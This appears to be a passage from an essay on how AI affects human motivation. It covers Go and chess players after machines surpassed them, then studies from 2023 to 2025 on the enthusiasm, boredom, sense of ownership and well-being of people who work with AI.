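Other players kept playing and improved. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo's victories, and players also tried more new moves. They could now learn from programs stronger than any human. These findings show that skill survived, but not whether players enjoyed the game as much.

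Chess is more popular than ever, a quarter of a century after computers overtook the world champion. The website Chess.com had more than 200 million registered accounts by 2025, although some people have several and many are rarely used. People still want to beat other people at chess and watch them play. But professionals now spend much of their time memorising openings that computers have analysed. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of his generation, has promoted a version that shuffles the starting position so that players have to think for themselves from the first move.

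Chess and Go support Danaher's claim that people can find achievement, status and company in an activity that machines do better. They are much weaker evidence about work, because chess moves have no use outside the game, whereas most bakery customers want good bread.

### Motivation among people who use AI

AI has so far taken over parts of most jobs, and experiments on how people feel about this have had mixed results. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those with AI reported more enthusiasm and less anxiety and frustration. People working alone with AI felt about as positive as pairs without it, which suggests that AI can supply some of the encouragement people get from a colleague. But the exercise took only a day, so some of the excitement may have come from novelty.

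Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how people feel about their work after using AI. In four experiments involving 3,562 people, some participants used AI for a writing or brainstorming task, and everyone then did a different task alone. Those who had used AI did the first task better, but on the second their interest in the work fell by about 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by about 20 per cent. They also felt more in control without the AI. The two results are compatible, because AI could make one task more pleasant and the next duller by comparison. Neither study lasted long enough to show how someone feels after a year of such work.

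People also feel less ownership of what they produce with AI. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Sixteen of those without tools said the essay was fully their own, compared with nine of those who used ChatGPT and only six of those who used a search engine. This suggests that the feeling depends on getting help in general, not on AI in particular. The participants were writing for a laboratory, and an employee who had chosen the subject and would answer for the result might feel differently.

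Long-term evidence from workplaces is scarcer. Osea Giuntella and colleagues (2025) used German surveys from 2000 to 2020 and found no large effect of exposure to AI on workers' well-being or mental health. When exposure was measured by workers' own reports of using AI, it was associated with slightly lower satisfaction with life and work. A widely quoted 2024 preprint reported that AI had made materials scientists less satisfied with their jobs, but MIT disowned the paper in 2025 because the university had no confidence in the data. The German surveys are more trustworthy, but they predate ChatGPT and cover a period when AI could do far less of the work people take pride in.
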